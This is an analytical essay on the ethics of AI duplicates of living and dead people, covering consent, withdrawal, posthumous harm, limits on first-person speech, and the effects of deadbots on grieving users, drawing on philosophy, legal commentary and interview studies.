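| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Online participants with a degree | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

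The team had expected the experts to score at least 80%. The online participants did not score statistically better than chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts and blog readers rated how much an answer resembled what Dennett might say, while the online participants, most of whom had never heard of him, rated how much it resembled a real philosopher's answer.

DigiDan was also badly wrong at times. Of its 40 answers, nine fooled none of the experts. The experts gave one of these, which called consciousness one of the "great unmeasured forces in the universe", an average score of 1.20. The online participants gave it 3.59, which is higher than their average for Dennett's real answers. The two groups were judging different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a student who didn't know Dennett's work would have had little reason to doubt the answer. Another answer compared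 mistreating an animal to mistreating a stone. If someone had published that as Dennett's view, it could have harmed him.

Danaher and Nyholm judge DigiDan permissible because it appears to meet all five of their conditions. Dennett explicitly agreed to its creation and to the uses the researchers proposed. The project had some research value. Participants knew that a computer had written four of the five answers, the researchers took precautions against harm, and nothing in the project required Dennett's real presence. Danaher and Nyholm add that the project was probably also a good idea.

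Their verdict covers a supervised experiment, not a public chatbot. Schwitzgebel and colleagues advise caution before releasing such a model, even with the author's permission, and want every output labelled as computer-generated.

The scores reflect the technology of 2022. The model had no memory of earlier questions, and the team assumed that experts would have exposed it in a real conversation. A developer today would start from a far more capable model, so 51% is a poor guide to how convincing a duplicate can now be. The difference between expert and lay readers may last longer, because someone who doesn't know what a person thinks has nothing to check the duplicate against.

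### What consent has to include

Danaher and Nyholm think the represented person should know who is copying them and why, be able to try the duplicate before anyone else does, and be able to veto its release. Anyone who plans to change its form or use must ask for consent again. They warn against the kind of consent given to software licences, which people accept without reading.

The choice also has to be free, which is hard to ensure at work. Mondaq's *AI digital twins in the workplace*, on UK employment law, advises that employees who refuse to be duplicated are unlikely to be in serious breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires them to cooperate. An employer who tries to force them may face a claim for constructive dismissal. But the employer may already hold years of their emails, and the article questions whether employees could reasonably have expected their everyday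 messages to be used to make a duplicate.

People have reasons to agree to be duplicated. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, point out that an influencer's duplicate can bring in money and attention and free up time for closer relationships. But the influencer doesn't experience the extra conversations her duplicate has, because she isn't present for them.

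The influencer Caryn Marjorie has said she made CarynAI to help her reply to nearly 300,000 messages a day. According to Kozlovski, it soon became a paid service at up to a dollar a minute. One user spent thousands of dollars and credited the conversations with helping him manage post-traumatic stress disorder. The move to paid chat was planned, so the renewal rule would cover it. Neither Marjorie nor the developer planned the therapeutic use, and there was no obvious point at which anyone would have asked her about it. A consent agreement therefore needs someone to check how people are using the duplicate, as well as a promise to ask before changing it.

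### Consenting to unpredictable speech

A more basic objection to relying on consent is that nobody can give informed consent to a generative duplicate's speech, because nobody knows in advance what it will say.

A represented person could consent to a risk of false speech, much as a patient can consent to an operation without knowing how it will turn out. The patient needs to know the main risks, roughly how common they are and who will treat any complications. Likewise, the developer must first measure the risk of false speech, and telling someone that the system "may make mistakes" is not enough. A more useful disclosure might resemble the result of DigiDan's test, in which people who knew Dennett's work well never picked nine of the 40 answers as his.

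A preview protects a person less than it seems to. Suppose she would reject one reply in 100. If she reads 100 replies before release, the chance that she sees no bad ones is about 37% (0.99^100). Reuters found that users had interacted with the Meta employee's bots more than 10 million times. At that scale, the same error rate would produce about 100,000 bad replies. The calculation assumes that the public asks the same sorts of questions as the person testing the duplicate, which is optimistic.

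A developer can reduce the uncertainty by giving the duplicate less freedom. *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) discusses an argument by Eric Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a duplicate of Schwitzgebel. Sharma argues that every duplicate trades fidelity to a person's existing work against novelty. The range runs from only retrieving quotations, a use of DigiDan that Dennett discussed, to giving random or generic answers. A person who agrees to quotations knows almost exactly what the duplicate can say, although a quotation can still mislead out of context. Consent becomes less informed as the duplicate is allowed more novelty.

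Even a duplicate that faithfully reflects what someone has said can misrepresent their current views, because people change their minds. One question in the experiment was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they can't act on them, and only five of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven picked one in which DigiDan suggested that some robots already had beliefs. Schwitzgebel explains that this answer was closer to the view that had made Dennett famous decades earlier, and that Dennett had since become more sceptical about AI. A duplicate therefore reflects what someone said at one time, or an average of what they have said over the years. Consent given at 40 may cover a duplicate that still expresses the person's views from that age when they are 60.

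Nobody can agree in advance to each statement their duplicate will make, but people can agree to a limited risk if they know the topics, the audience and the error rate. Even then, the duplicate's statements are extrapolations, and nobody should treat them as the person's own words.

### Enforcing withdrawal

A duplicate is easiest to withdraw when one company runs it on its own servers and a contract obliges that company to stop. Even so, Kozlovski asks whether Marjorie could take CarynAI off the market by herself once users had become attached to it. It would be odd if she couldn't. The users' distress is a reason to give notice and end the service gently, but it doesn't oblige her to let strangers use her personality indefinitely.

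A person who withdraws consent can stop the official service, the payments and any claim that they approve of the duplicate, but they can't stop every use, because other people may have copied it or be able to rebuild it. People should know about this limit before they agree, since it is part of what they are consenting to.

Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, argue that enforceable rights must back Danaher and Nyholm's principle. They want people to have "dominion" over the data that makes up their digital identity, including rights to exclude others, authorise uses, share in the profits and have a duplicate deleted. They also want personal data to stay private unless its owner opts in. Jurcys co-founded a company that works on personal data, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

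These rights would considerably strengthen the Shandong employee's position. They are harder to apply to John's chatbot of Abigail, because her messages to him are also part of his history. An enforceable right to delete the chatbot would help her more than owning the messages would.

### Identity checks, limits, pay and removal

An identity check at creation tries to establish that the person building a duplicate is the person it represents, or has that person's permission. A voice-cloning service could ask the customer to read a new sentence aloud, then compare that reading with the uploaded recordings. A chatbot service could require identification before it accepts a real person's name and photographs. Checks like these might have stopped many of the celebrity bots that ordinary users made with Meta's tool.

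Identity checks would not have helped in several other cases. Grammarly's owner chose the experts itself, and a Meta employee made some of the Swift bots. Criminals and co-workers can use software that has no checks. The checks also confirm only identity, so EBY could have passed one with a genuine brand ambassador. Identity checks are therefore most useful against casual impersonation on large platforms.

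The EBY dispute shows why a contract should list permitted uses and forbid everything else. For a performer, the list might cover one film and exclude advertising and nudity. For an employee, it might allow questions about old projects for six months but forbid contact with clients. Developers can build some of these limits into the software, for example by blocking topics or setting an end date, so that the person doesn't have to catch each breach themselves.

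Payment terms can compensate a person for the value taken from them, but they do little about other harms. A fee or a share of revenue would address part of the musicians' complaint against Suno, and Skellett's rental idea would give a former employee an income. But if Angwin had been paid, the bad advice would still have carried her name. A continuing share of revenue also gives the person a reason to tolerate uses they would otherwise have stopped.

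How soon a company can remove a duplicate depends on how soon someone finds it. Grammarly's owner disabled expert review after about a week of criticism, but the feature had launched the year before. Meta deleted about a dozen bots shortly before Reuters published its story. A 24-hour removal deadline that started only when someone complained would have changed little in either case. Platforms could find duplicates sooner by searching for well-known names themselves and by notifying people when a user creates a public bot of them.

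### Correcting, objecting and suing

A living person can publicly correct a duplicate that misrepresents their views. They can complain to the company, as several of Grammarly's experts did before the feature disappeared. They can also sue in their own name and tell the court what the duplicate has done to their work and reputation.

In practice, famous people can use these powers more easily than others. Crabtree-Ireland told Reuters that high-profile artists can already bring right-of-publicity claims against Meta, and the commercial value of a famous name is easier to prove. An obscure academic with the same complaint has less money to pursue it and can expect smaller damages. *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas* (Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick, 2026) finds that existing law is fragmented among fields such as intellectual property, data protection and contract. Even famous people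 aren't always protected. In November 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and other British actors demanded urgent action against AI deepfakes (The A.V. Club, *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*, 2026).

People must also find out that the duplicate exists. Angwin learned only from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name, according to Bloomberg's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026).

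Dennett had the advantage of knowing about his duplicate from the start. In July 2022 he wrote to the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer to the robot question. He still held that chess computers were very limited agents that could be said to have beliefs. DigiDan's answer may therefore have been closer to his view than his own short reply suggested, and the researchers know this only because he told them. He died in 2024 and can no longer correct either answer.

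## Can a dead person be harmed, and what protects the dead?

A false answer from DigiDan would mislead its readers, but philosophers disagree about whether it could also harm Dennett now that he is dead. Kozlovski and Makhortykh assume that a deadbot can harm the person it represents. That assumption needs an argument, because at first it seems that nothing can harm someone who no longer exists.

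### The case for posthumous harm

In *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg starts from a common legal definition of harm as the invasion of a person's interests. People have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Wanting something isn't enough. A football fan who hasn't bet on the match may badly want his team to win, but Feinberg thinks he usually has no interest in the result. A want creates an interest only if it is stable and deep-rooted, and if the person can reasonably hope for the outcome and do something to bring it about.

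Feinberg then distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, which occurs when the thing someone wanted happens, from its satisfaction, which is the pleasure they feel when they believe it has happened. Either can occur without the other. Feinberg ties harm to fulfilment because people mostly want the thing itself and not just the feeling. The dead can no longer feel satisfaction, but events can still fulfil or thwart some of the wants they had. An interest in a good reputation, the success of a cause or the welfare of one's children can outlast the person who had it, although an interest in enjoying a dream house ends at death.

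Feinberg argues that the dead can be harmed even though they can never know about it, since the living can also be harmed without knowing. Suppose someone libels him to hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They despise him, but he never hears of it. He thinks this harms his interest in his reputation, and he asks why harm should require knowledge after death if it doesn't before.

He supports this with three cases about a man who gives thirty years to building an institution:

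- **Case A:** The institution collapses in disgrace a month before he dies. His friends hide the news, and he dies content.
- **Case B:** The institution is healthy when he dies, begins to founder a month later and collapses within a year.
- **Case C:** It collapses after his death because conspirators spread lies about him and break solemn promises they had made to him.

Feinberg expects most people to agree that the collapse in Case A harms the man. The only difference he finds in Case B is that the man is dead. He offers Case C for readers who still have doubts. The conspirators in that case have betrayed someone, and the obvious candidate is the man they made the promises to. If a dead man can be betrayed, Feinberg sees no special difficulty in saying he can be harmed.

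In 1984, the philosopher George Pitcher gave a more definite account of who is harmed. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains that Pitcher thought a posthumous event harms the person who was alive before the death. One of his examples concerns Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Suppose that William had a condition that made his early death inevitable. Pitcher thinks that having a son who was going to die young was a misfortune for Berkeley all along, and would have been one even if Berkeley had died first and never found out.

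Pitcher denied that harming the dead involves backward causation. Writing while Reagan was president, he said that if the world blew up during the next presidency, that would make it true even during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, slandering someone after their death makes it true that, while they were alive, they were going to be slandered.

On either account, a deadbot harms the dead person only if it defeats something that mattered to them. Laura, the grandmother whose deadbot recommended a delivery service, had probably never formed a wish about chatbots. But she may well have cared how her family would remember her, and the advertisement could damage their memory of her. A deadbot could do much less harm to a man who didn't mind what anyone said about him after his death.

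### The objection that nobody is left to harm

Ernest Partridge argued that the dead have no interests, because an interest needs someone to have it and after death there is no such person. *The interests of the dead* sets this argument against Feinberg's view. For the same reason, Partridge doubted that anyone can literally owe the dead anything, since that would mean saying "We owe X to P, and there is no P." He still argued that morality requires the living to keep promises made to people who have since died and not to slander them, but he based these duties on the interests of the living. *Feinberg's Theory of “Preposthumous” Harm* raises the same difficulty about a later book of Feinberg's, since harm seems to need a subject and death seems to remove it.

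Pitcher can answer that the subject did exist, at an earlier time. Critics also attack his definition of harm, which covers any event contrary to a person's more important desires or interests. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* gives the example of Mrs White, whose life revolved around her business. On Pitcher's definition, she is harmed if the business fails after she dies, and the article calls the definition "false and useless". It does look too broad, because people have strong desires about many things that don't concern them. Feinberg narrows it by requiring that the person have a stake in what happens, and Mrs White plainly had a stake in her own company.

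Hauskeller raises two further objections to Pitcher's view. First, if it was already true during a writer's life that someone would destroy his book after his death, the future seems to have been fixed in advance. If the future was open, the later event must somehow change the past. Second, a life would never be complete. If a philosopher's masterpiece burned after his death, a copy turned up 200 years later, and everyone had forgotten it a thousand years after that, the verdict on his life would keep changing long after he died.

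The worry about a fixed future is less serious than it looks, because later events often give earlier things new descriptions. When a man dies, the letter he posted the day before becomes the last one he ever wrote, even though his death need not have been fated and nothing happens to the letter. The two sides disagree about whether "harmed" can be a description of this kind, or whether harm has to make some difference to a life as the person lives it.

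Hauskeller thinks the dead cannot be harmed, because harming people is like kicking them, which is possible only if they are there. He applies similar reasoning to the living, and accepts that if his wife had an affair he never discovered, it would not harm him. By the same reasoning, John's secret chatbot of Abigail would not harm her unless she found out or it affected her in some other way. Many people will find that hard to believe, which is the main weakness of Hauskeller's objection.

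But Hauskeller thinks the affair would still wrong him. In his view, wronging people is more like remembering them, which is possible after they are gone. Someone who ignores a dead person's wishes may seriously wrong them without harming them. For a company deciding how to treat the dead, this comes close to Feinberg's conclusion, because a serious wrong is reason enough to refrain.

### Protection that doesn't depend on posthumous harm

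Even if nothing can harm the dead, several safeguards would still be worth having. Partridge's own argument for keeping promises to the dead starts from the fact that living people make plans for what will happen after they die. A dying woman has some peace of mind if a company promises never to duplicate her. If companies routinely broke such promises once customers had died, later customers would have no reason to believe them. This argument covers wishes that people express or that a general rule allows them to take for granted, so it does little to protect Laura, who died before duplication services were widely known.

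Fear of misuse also affects what people are willing to leave behind. A survivor may refuse to record her testimony if she sees that a museum turned an earlier recording into a chatbot that comments on current wars, and historians would then lose her account. A rule that protects the testimony of the dead would therefore benefit her while she is alive and historians later.

Invented quotations damage the historical record, whether or not they harm the person quoted. Anyone who hears them learns something false about the past and may repeat it.

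These reasons are weakest where the misuse is entirely private. Spitale and Germani cite a warning about digital "puppetry", which means making a deadbot say things the dead person would never have agreed to say. Suppose a man does this alone with a dead woman's deadbot and then deletes the conversation. No living person has lost anything, and the record is intact. Hauskeller could still hold that the man has wronged her. Feinberg would ask whether she had a stake in not being used like this. Partridge would say that nothing the man does can harm her. The dispute therefore matters most for private deadbots. A museum has good reasons to adopt much the same safeguards whichever side is right.

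### Eva Kor's forgiveness

Kozlovski and Makhortykh distinguish three kinds of harm to a dead person, which affect legacy, dignity and agency, and use Eva Kor as their example. Kor was born in a Romanian village in 1934 and deported to Auschwitz with her family, of whom only she and her twin sister, Miriam, survived. The twins were among about 3,000 children whom Josef Mengele used in medical experiments.

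On 27 January 1995, fifty years after the liberation of Auschwitz, Kor returned there with Hans Münch, a doctor who had worked alongside Mengele. A court in Krakow had acquitted Münch of war crimes in 1947. At the ruins of the gas chambers, he signed a statement describing how they had operated. Kor read out and signed a document that included the sentence "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis." Other survivors still find her position controversial. She recorded an interview for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016 and died in 2019.

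A duplicate would damage Kor's legacy if it misrepresented what she believed. A model that drifts towards the most common testimonies will make her sound angrier than she was. A developer who notices this might train the model harder on her best-known statements, which are about forgiveness, and produce a duplicate that expresses only forgiveness. That would also misrepresent her, because she spoke of anger, resentment and sorrow too. Kozlovski and Makhortykh admit that the right balance is difficult to determine. Counting how often she mentioned each feeling wouldn't settle it, since interviewers presumably asked about forgiveness more than anything else.

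Even a small change of wording could matter. Kor forgave "in my own name", which leaves other survivors free to refuse. A duplicate that said survivors should forgive would keep her theme but turn her personal decision into a demand on other survivors.

Harm to Kor's dignity comes from how someone uses her duplicate, even if its words are accurate. The clearest cases would be using it to advertise a product or spread neo-Nazi propaganda. Kozlovski and Makhortykh are less sure about a museum campaign in which the duplicate invites people to come and hear it speak. Kor might have consented to publicity, but they worry that the campaign would reduce her to a marionette. The worry seems greater if the invitation is generated than if she recorded it herself, because a generated invitation lets the museum decide what she asks of people.

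A duplicate threatens Kor's agency when it applies her beliefs to matters she never addressed, such as the Rwandan genocide or the war in Ukraine. Kozlovski and Makhortykh see nothing wrong with wondering what a historical figure would have thought of a modern event, but they are troubled when the guess is presented as the person's own words. Forgiving was something Kor decided to do, so even if a good model correctly predicts that she would have forgiven someone else, she has not forgiven them.

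Feinberg's theory fits some of these harms better than others. Kor spent years explaining her forgiveness in public, so she had an obvious stake in how people would remember it. Dignity depends less on what she wanted, and "wrong" may describe the neo-Nazi video better than "harm" does. Agency is the hardest to fit, because a dead person has no more decisions to make. A duplicate can take away her control over which statements count as hers, and protecting the historical record is reason enough to prevent that.

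### What three people authorised before they died

The Dadbot, Michael Bommer's Eternos voice and Joshua Barbeau's simulation of Jessica Pereira differ in how much the dead person agreed to. Barbeau made his simulation eight years after Pereira, his fiancée, died, using Project December, a website that lets users build a chatbot of anyone. The table draws on the public record Shi and DiFranzo assembled.

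| | Dadbot | Eternos | Project December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented person | John Vlahos | Michael Bommer | Jessica Pereira |
| Part they played | Gave about a dozen interviews, at first as an oral history | Recorded 300 phrases and answers about his life and views | None that the record shows |
| What the system can say | Recordings and scripted replies based on the interviews | His stories, and new answers in his synthetic voice | New text modelled on old messages and a short description |
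| Who controls it | His son | The company and, reportedly, his wife | Barbeau and the company |

John Vlahos willingly supplied the Dadbot's material, but there is no sign of a formal document setting out what his son could do with it. The lack of one matters little as long as the program stays within the family and plays his own stories, but it would matter more if someone connected the interview transcripts to a modern language model.

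Bommer agreed to more, since he knew that the system would compose answers he had never given. According to Eternos, the system combined the company's own model with outside language models, so some of what his family hears depends on software that other firms control. A German report said that the duplicate would belong to his wife, who could have it deleted.

Pereira left no known permission. Barbeau knew her intimately and was probably the best judge of whether the chatbot sounded like her, but that doesn't show whether she would have wanted it. Spitale and Germani similarly point out that someone might be happy for her family to read her diary after she dies, but not want an AI to use it to produce new statements in her name.

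Consent before death settles who authorised the duplicate, and often where its material came from. Shi and DiFranzo find that it does not settle who inherits control, whether the intended users want the duplicate, what happens if the company closes, or whether the duplicate may be moved to a different model.

Project December has already changed models. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 until OpenAI cut off its access over concerns about bots that imitate real people without their explicit consent, and it now uses its own models. A simulation rebuilt on the new models would draw on the same messages but could answer the same question differently. Bommer's duplicate could change in the same way, and his voice would make the change harder to notice.

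The company running the duplicate may not be able to keep the original model forever, because the model's provider can withdraw it. A dying person could instead approve answers to a set of questions that matter to them. The company would put the same questions to each new model and compare its answers with the approved ones. This would catch a model that had reversed the person's views on religion, but not one that failed only on questions outside the set. The person should also decide what happens after a failed test, for example whether the company goes back to playing recordings or shuts the duplicate down.

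### Instructions left in life

*Governing Ghostbots* (Edwards, Harbinja and McVey, 2023) proposes letting people put an enforceable "do not bot me" clause in a paper or digital will. At present, such a clause would often have little legal backing. *From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the EU's data protection law nor its AI Act gives rights to the dead, although individual countries can add protections. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) reports that a US model law on access to digital assets after death deals mainly with email and social media accounts, and warns that a provider's terms of service may override what the person wanted.

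Cunneen and colleagues compare this with the trade in stolen corpses that supplied medical schools in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A professor in Dublin told his students that the law could not punish them for taking only a body, but that they could be hanged for taking even a stocking, because the stocking was property. The law has a similar gap for data, since copyright may cover a dead woman's letters but not a chatbot that imitates her style. The Anatomy Act of 1832 brought reform, and over time people began to donate their bodies voluntarily. Cunneen and colleagues want equivalents for data, including advance directives, trustees, a donor card, and a right to have one's digital twin either continued or erased.

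A clause in a will can fail for practical reasons. The will may go unread until weeks after the death, and a company can't know what the will contains unless someone tells it or there is a public register. Many companies don't seem to check whether the dead person gave permission. Of the 93 services that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 53 relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material. A will also mainly directs the people who handle the estate, so the clause probably couldn't stop a friend from describing the dead woman to a general chatbot unless the law gave it wider force.

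Most people will leave no instructions, so the default matters more than a "Do not bot me" clause. Such a clause is an opt-out, which leaves people who say nothing unprotected. Spitale and Germani prefer an opt-in, which would allow a deadbot only if the person explicitly decided to permit it while alive. This would have protected Laura and Pereira. A strict opt-in would also rule out duplicates of survivors such as Primo Levi, who left a rich written testimony but died before anyone could have asked him. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think that duplicates could bring neglected older survivors like him to new audiences.

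A workable compromise would require an opt-in for duplicates that generate new speech, and allow museums to build systems that only quote published testimony. Kor's case supports this distinction, because her agreement to be interviewed on film in 2016 should not count as permission for a model to answer in her place.

### A waiting period after death

Another possible safeguard is to forbid duplicates for a fixed time after a death, unless the person authorised one. Ending the ban at some point seems sensible. Kozlovski and Makhortykh observe that asking for Julius Caesar's consent would be comical, and they expect consent to matter less as the Holocaust becomes more distant.

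Legal protection against duplication after death could last as long as copyright, which in the EU and the United States generally runs for the author's life plus 70 years. Under that rule, nobody could make an unauthorised duplicate of Kor until 2090.

The analogy is weak, because copyright doesn't make anyone wait. It gives the heirs exclusive control, and they can sell a licence immediately. It also exists largely to reward authors and then release their work to the public, which has little to do with preventing misrepresentation. A long wait may even make misrepresentation more likely, because the people best able to notice errors in Kor's duplicate are those who knew her, and almost all of them will have died by 2090.

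*Speaking of the Dead* argues that it is as wrong to disrespect the good name of someone long dead as that of someone who died recently, which is a deeper problem for any time limit. This can be reconciled with the example of Caesar, because time may remove the need for permission without making it acceptable to attribute false statements to someone. So when a waiting period ends, developers should be free to build the duplicate, but the rules about what it may say should stay in place.

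A short wait is better justified, because six months or a year would give an executor time to find the will, check it for instructions and tell the companies concerned.

### Unanswered questions and the word "I"

The remaining safeguards limit what a duplicate can say, and so protect people who left no instructions. One is to refuse questions that the archive doesn't cover, as the recording of Kor does by playing a stock clip. Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that a generative duplicate could answer far more questions but doesn't have to answer them all, and that AI could help recognise the inappropriate ones.

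It will sometimes be hard to tell whether Kor's testimony covers a question. A question about Ukraine is clearly outside it, but "Should people forgive those who invade their country?" sounds like her subject, even though almost any answer would amount to an opinion on Ukraine. The system should treat such a question as uncovered unless she discussed that situation herself.

Kor recorded her own refusals to answer questions. But if the duplicate's software generates "I would rather not discuss that" in her voice, it suggests that she had a view and chose to keep it private. A neutral voice explaining that her testimony doesn't cover the question would be more accurate.

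The other safeguard concerns the duplicate's use of "I". Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider a duplicate that never says "I" and instead uses phrases such as "Eva mentioned". They think this could make the conversation less immersive, so they suggest a compromise in which the duplicate says "I" when it quotes the testimony and adds a disclaimer when it goes beyond the testimony. In their example, Kor's duplicate says "I did not work as a Sonderkommando" (a prisoner whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers) and then reports what another witness described.

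That example shows why the rule should be stricter. Unless Kor spoke that sentence herself, the disclaimer is one more invented first-person statement. It would be safer to use "I" only for her actual words and have a separate narrator say everything else. It is also much easier to test whether Kor said a sentence than whether she would have said it, so a developer could partly automate the check by comparing every first-person sentence with the transcript and blocking any that doesn't match.

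A duplicate could follow the rule and still misrepresent her by quoting only her remarks about forgiveness, so someone who knows the whole testimony has to review which passages it selects. The narrator can also speculate badly, though listeners will at least know that the speculation isn't hers.

These limits suit some duplicates better than others. The Dadbot's recorded stories and songs would meet them, but some of its scripted replies would have to come from a narrator. Bommer's duplicate would have to stop giving new answers as "I", even though he agreed to them, so for him the rule should be a default that he could waive. Barbeau's simulation could not follow the rule and still hold a conversation, because it could then attribute to Pereira only sentences she had already written.

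## What does talking to a deadbot do to the bereaved?

Barbeau knew that he wasn't really talking to Jessica Pereira, but said that "your emotions are not an intellectual thing". *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* pairs his remark with the experience of Christi Angel, who felt that she was talking to her dead partner, Cameroun, although she knew she was using an AI system. When the deadbot told her that Cameroun was "in hell", Angel, a practising Christian, was badly distressed.

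The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler compare conversations with deadbots to a game of make-believe, in which mourners talk as if the dead person were present without believing it. If they are right, most bereaved users would learn nothing new from an AI label. But a mourner can start to believe the pretence. Rebecca Nolan was building a deadbot of her father when she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her thought that if the deadbot worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

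### Continuing bonds

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists followed Freud in thinking that mourners had to detach themselves from the dead before they could attach themselves to other people. On that view, a deadbot looks harmful because it keeps the mourner attached to the dead. In 1996 Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman proposed a different theory, called continuing bonds, which holds that many people keep up a relationship with someone who has died and that this is a normal part of mourning.

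A mourner's bond with a dead person can centre on an object, such as a photograph, a coat or a grave. It can also consist of experiences, such as sensing the dead person nearby or imagining a conversation with them. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* cites research in which such bonds helped people say goodbye, settle unfinished business or get reassurance. Many mourners hide these bonds for fear that friends will think they are grieving wrongly.

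Doctors diagnose unhealthy grief as prolonged grief disorder when symptoms last at least six months (under the World Health Organization's manual) or twelve (under the American one) and cause serious distress or impair the person's life beyond what their culture or religion would lead one to expect. Contact with the dead is not itself a criterion. A widow who has said goodnight to her husband's photograph for 20 years but otherwise lives normally does not have the disorder, and a man who can no longer work after his wife's death might have it even if he never speaks to her.

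A second theory, the dual-process model, helps explain when contact could become a problem. Some grieving activities deal with the loss itself, such as yearning for the person or going over memories, while others deal with the life that follows, such as learning to manage the household accounts or making new friends. Healthy mourners alternate between the two, and getting stuck in either makes prolonged grief more likely. Talking to a deadbot belongs to the first kind, so the risk is that it displaces the second.

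Continuing bonds theory therefore removes one objection to deadbots, but it doesn't show that they are safe. A deadbot replaces the answers a mourner would have imagined with a language model's, and this can interfere with a bond that was already working. Nolan's father died when she was 14, and for years she told him her news in her head and imagined his answers. Fifteen years after his death, she began training a deadbot on recordings he had made. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’* (Beauchemin, 2026) quotes her as saying it now feels as though "he has been removed outside of me and lives inside of a computer". She misses the old conversations and wishes she had never made the deadbot.

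### What long-term users report

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China about their deadbots, including the woman who couldn't place her grandmother's story about the scarf. They recruited participants on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. All the participants had talked to a deadbot, by text or voice, for at least a month, half of them for six months or less and the longest for two years. They were aged between 17 and 40, and 20 were women. Half were mourning a grandparent and seven a parent.

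Seventeen of the 26 used Doubao, a general chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, alone or with other software, so most had never bought a product designed for grief.

Most participants said the conversations brought relief, partly because they were private. When one woman told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, the friend answered that what was done was done and she had to move forward. Participants also worried about wearing out the people around them, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour. Another woman felt guilty because, while her grandmother was suffering, she had thought that death might be kinder. She called the deadbot and felt as if her grandmother were forgiving her, which helped even though she knew it wasn't real.

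Participants did a lot of work to get these results. They chose what to tell the deadbot, and one left out anything her family would have considered shameful. They also corrected replies that sounded wrong. One woman typed, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." When a deadbot of one man's uncle kept forgetting things, the man attributed this to his uncle's age.

This editing tends to make the dead seem better than they were. The chatbot's replies draw on material the user supplied, so the user keeps encountering the same chosen memories, which grow stronger. The woman who corrected her father's tone said she was gradually forgetting how stern and stubborn he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. People idealised the dead long before chatbots, and a kinder picture of a difficult father may be a comfort. But a chatbot, unlike a photograph album, adjusts each time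 the user dislikes something it says.

Li and Lan's evidence about dependence is mainly that many participants worried about relying on the deadbot too much. One man feared that he would invest his feelings in an imitation of his friend and be hurt again when he remembered it was only an AI. The software's mistakes often prompted this sort of reflection, which helped people keep their distance. Another man showed his AI grandfather new photographs of the village and said that doing so continued their relationship as if his grandfather were alive. That could be a healthy bond or the start of avoiding the loss, and a single interview isn't enough to tell which.

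The evidence for false memories is also weaker than it first appears. Li and Lan conclude that invented memories come to blur with real ones, and their clearest example is the scarf. But the woman said only that she couldn't tell whether the windy day had happened, not that she now remembered it. The deadbot had made her less sure of her past, which is a smaller harm than giving her a false memory.

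### What happens in a first conversation

The Colorado researchers studied people's first encounters with deadbots in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 16 participants spent about 20 minutes with each of two versions, in random order. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other was a narrator, something like a family archivist, who described the dead person in the third person. A researcher copied each message into ChatGPT, then checked and lightly edited the reply before passing it on, so each reply took 60 to 90 seconds.

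Most participants found the first-person version more vivid. One said it was giving her "the closure I needed so bad". Another preferred the narrator because the first-person version was "almost too real".

Participants cared more about whether a reply sounded right than whether it was correct. One man's deadbot got his stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and after that the man couldn't get back into the conversation. Another deadbot called a woman "mija", as her grandmother would have, but its other Spanish phrases were wrong and spoiled the effect. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, reported the study under a headline saying that the comfort survives factual mistakes. That fairly summarizes 40 minutes of conversation, but it also suggests that mourners could accept a false statement, since people who listen for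 the voice may not check the facts.

The narrator created less distance than its designers intended. Several participants called it "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as someone speaking about their relative. Bereaved users would therefore gain less from a rule that a deadbot may say "I" only when quoting the dead person, because a mourner who wants to talk to her grandmother may talk to the narrator as if it were her.

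Many participants thought regular use could make people dependent. They worried more about others than about themselves, and one feared that her brother could get addicted to looking for an explanation of a death, even though no answer would settle the question. These are guesses, because nobody in the study had used the deadbot for more than one session.

### What interviews can't show

Li and Lan acknowledge that recruiting online may have produced a group unusually open to the technology. Their entry requirement probably matters as much. It excluded anyone who tried a deadbot, hated it and stopped within a month, so the study will find more satisfied users than one that included everyone who started. The journalist Lottie Hayton might well have been excluded. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026), in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, describe how she made deadbots of both her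 parents. Hearing her father's voice moved her at first, but the poor likeness then left her depressed at having spent so long on the attempt, and she gave up and turned to her friends.

The interviews also have no comparison group. Grief usually eases with time, so someone who feels better after six months with a deadbot might have felt just as well without it. And if someone who talks to a deadbot for hours a day is grieving severely, their grief may already have been severe when they started. Neither study measured symptoms before and after participants used a deadbot. Few participants had suffered the losses that most often lead to prolonged grief. Nobody in either study was mourning a child or a spouse, and 23 of the 42 participants were mourning a grandparent.

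A better study would recruit bereaved people who had never used a deadbot and randomly assign some of them to use one. Others could listen to old recordings or receive ordinary support. Researchers would measure grief symptoms for at least a year and keep track of those who dropped out. No such trial appears to exist.

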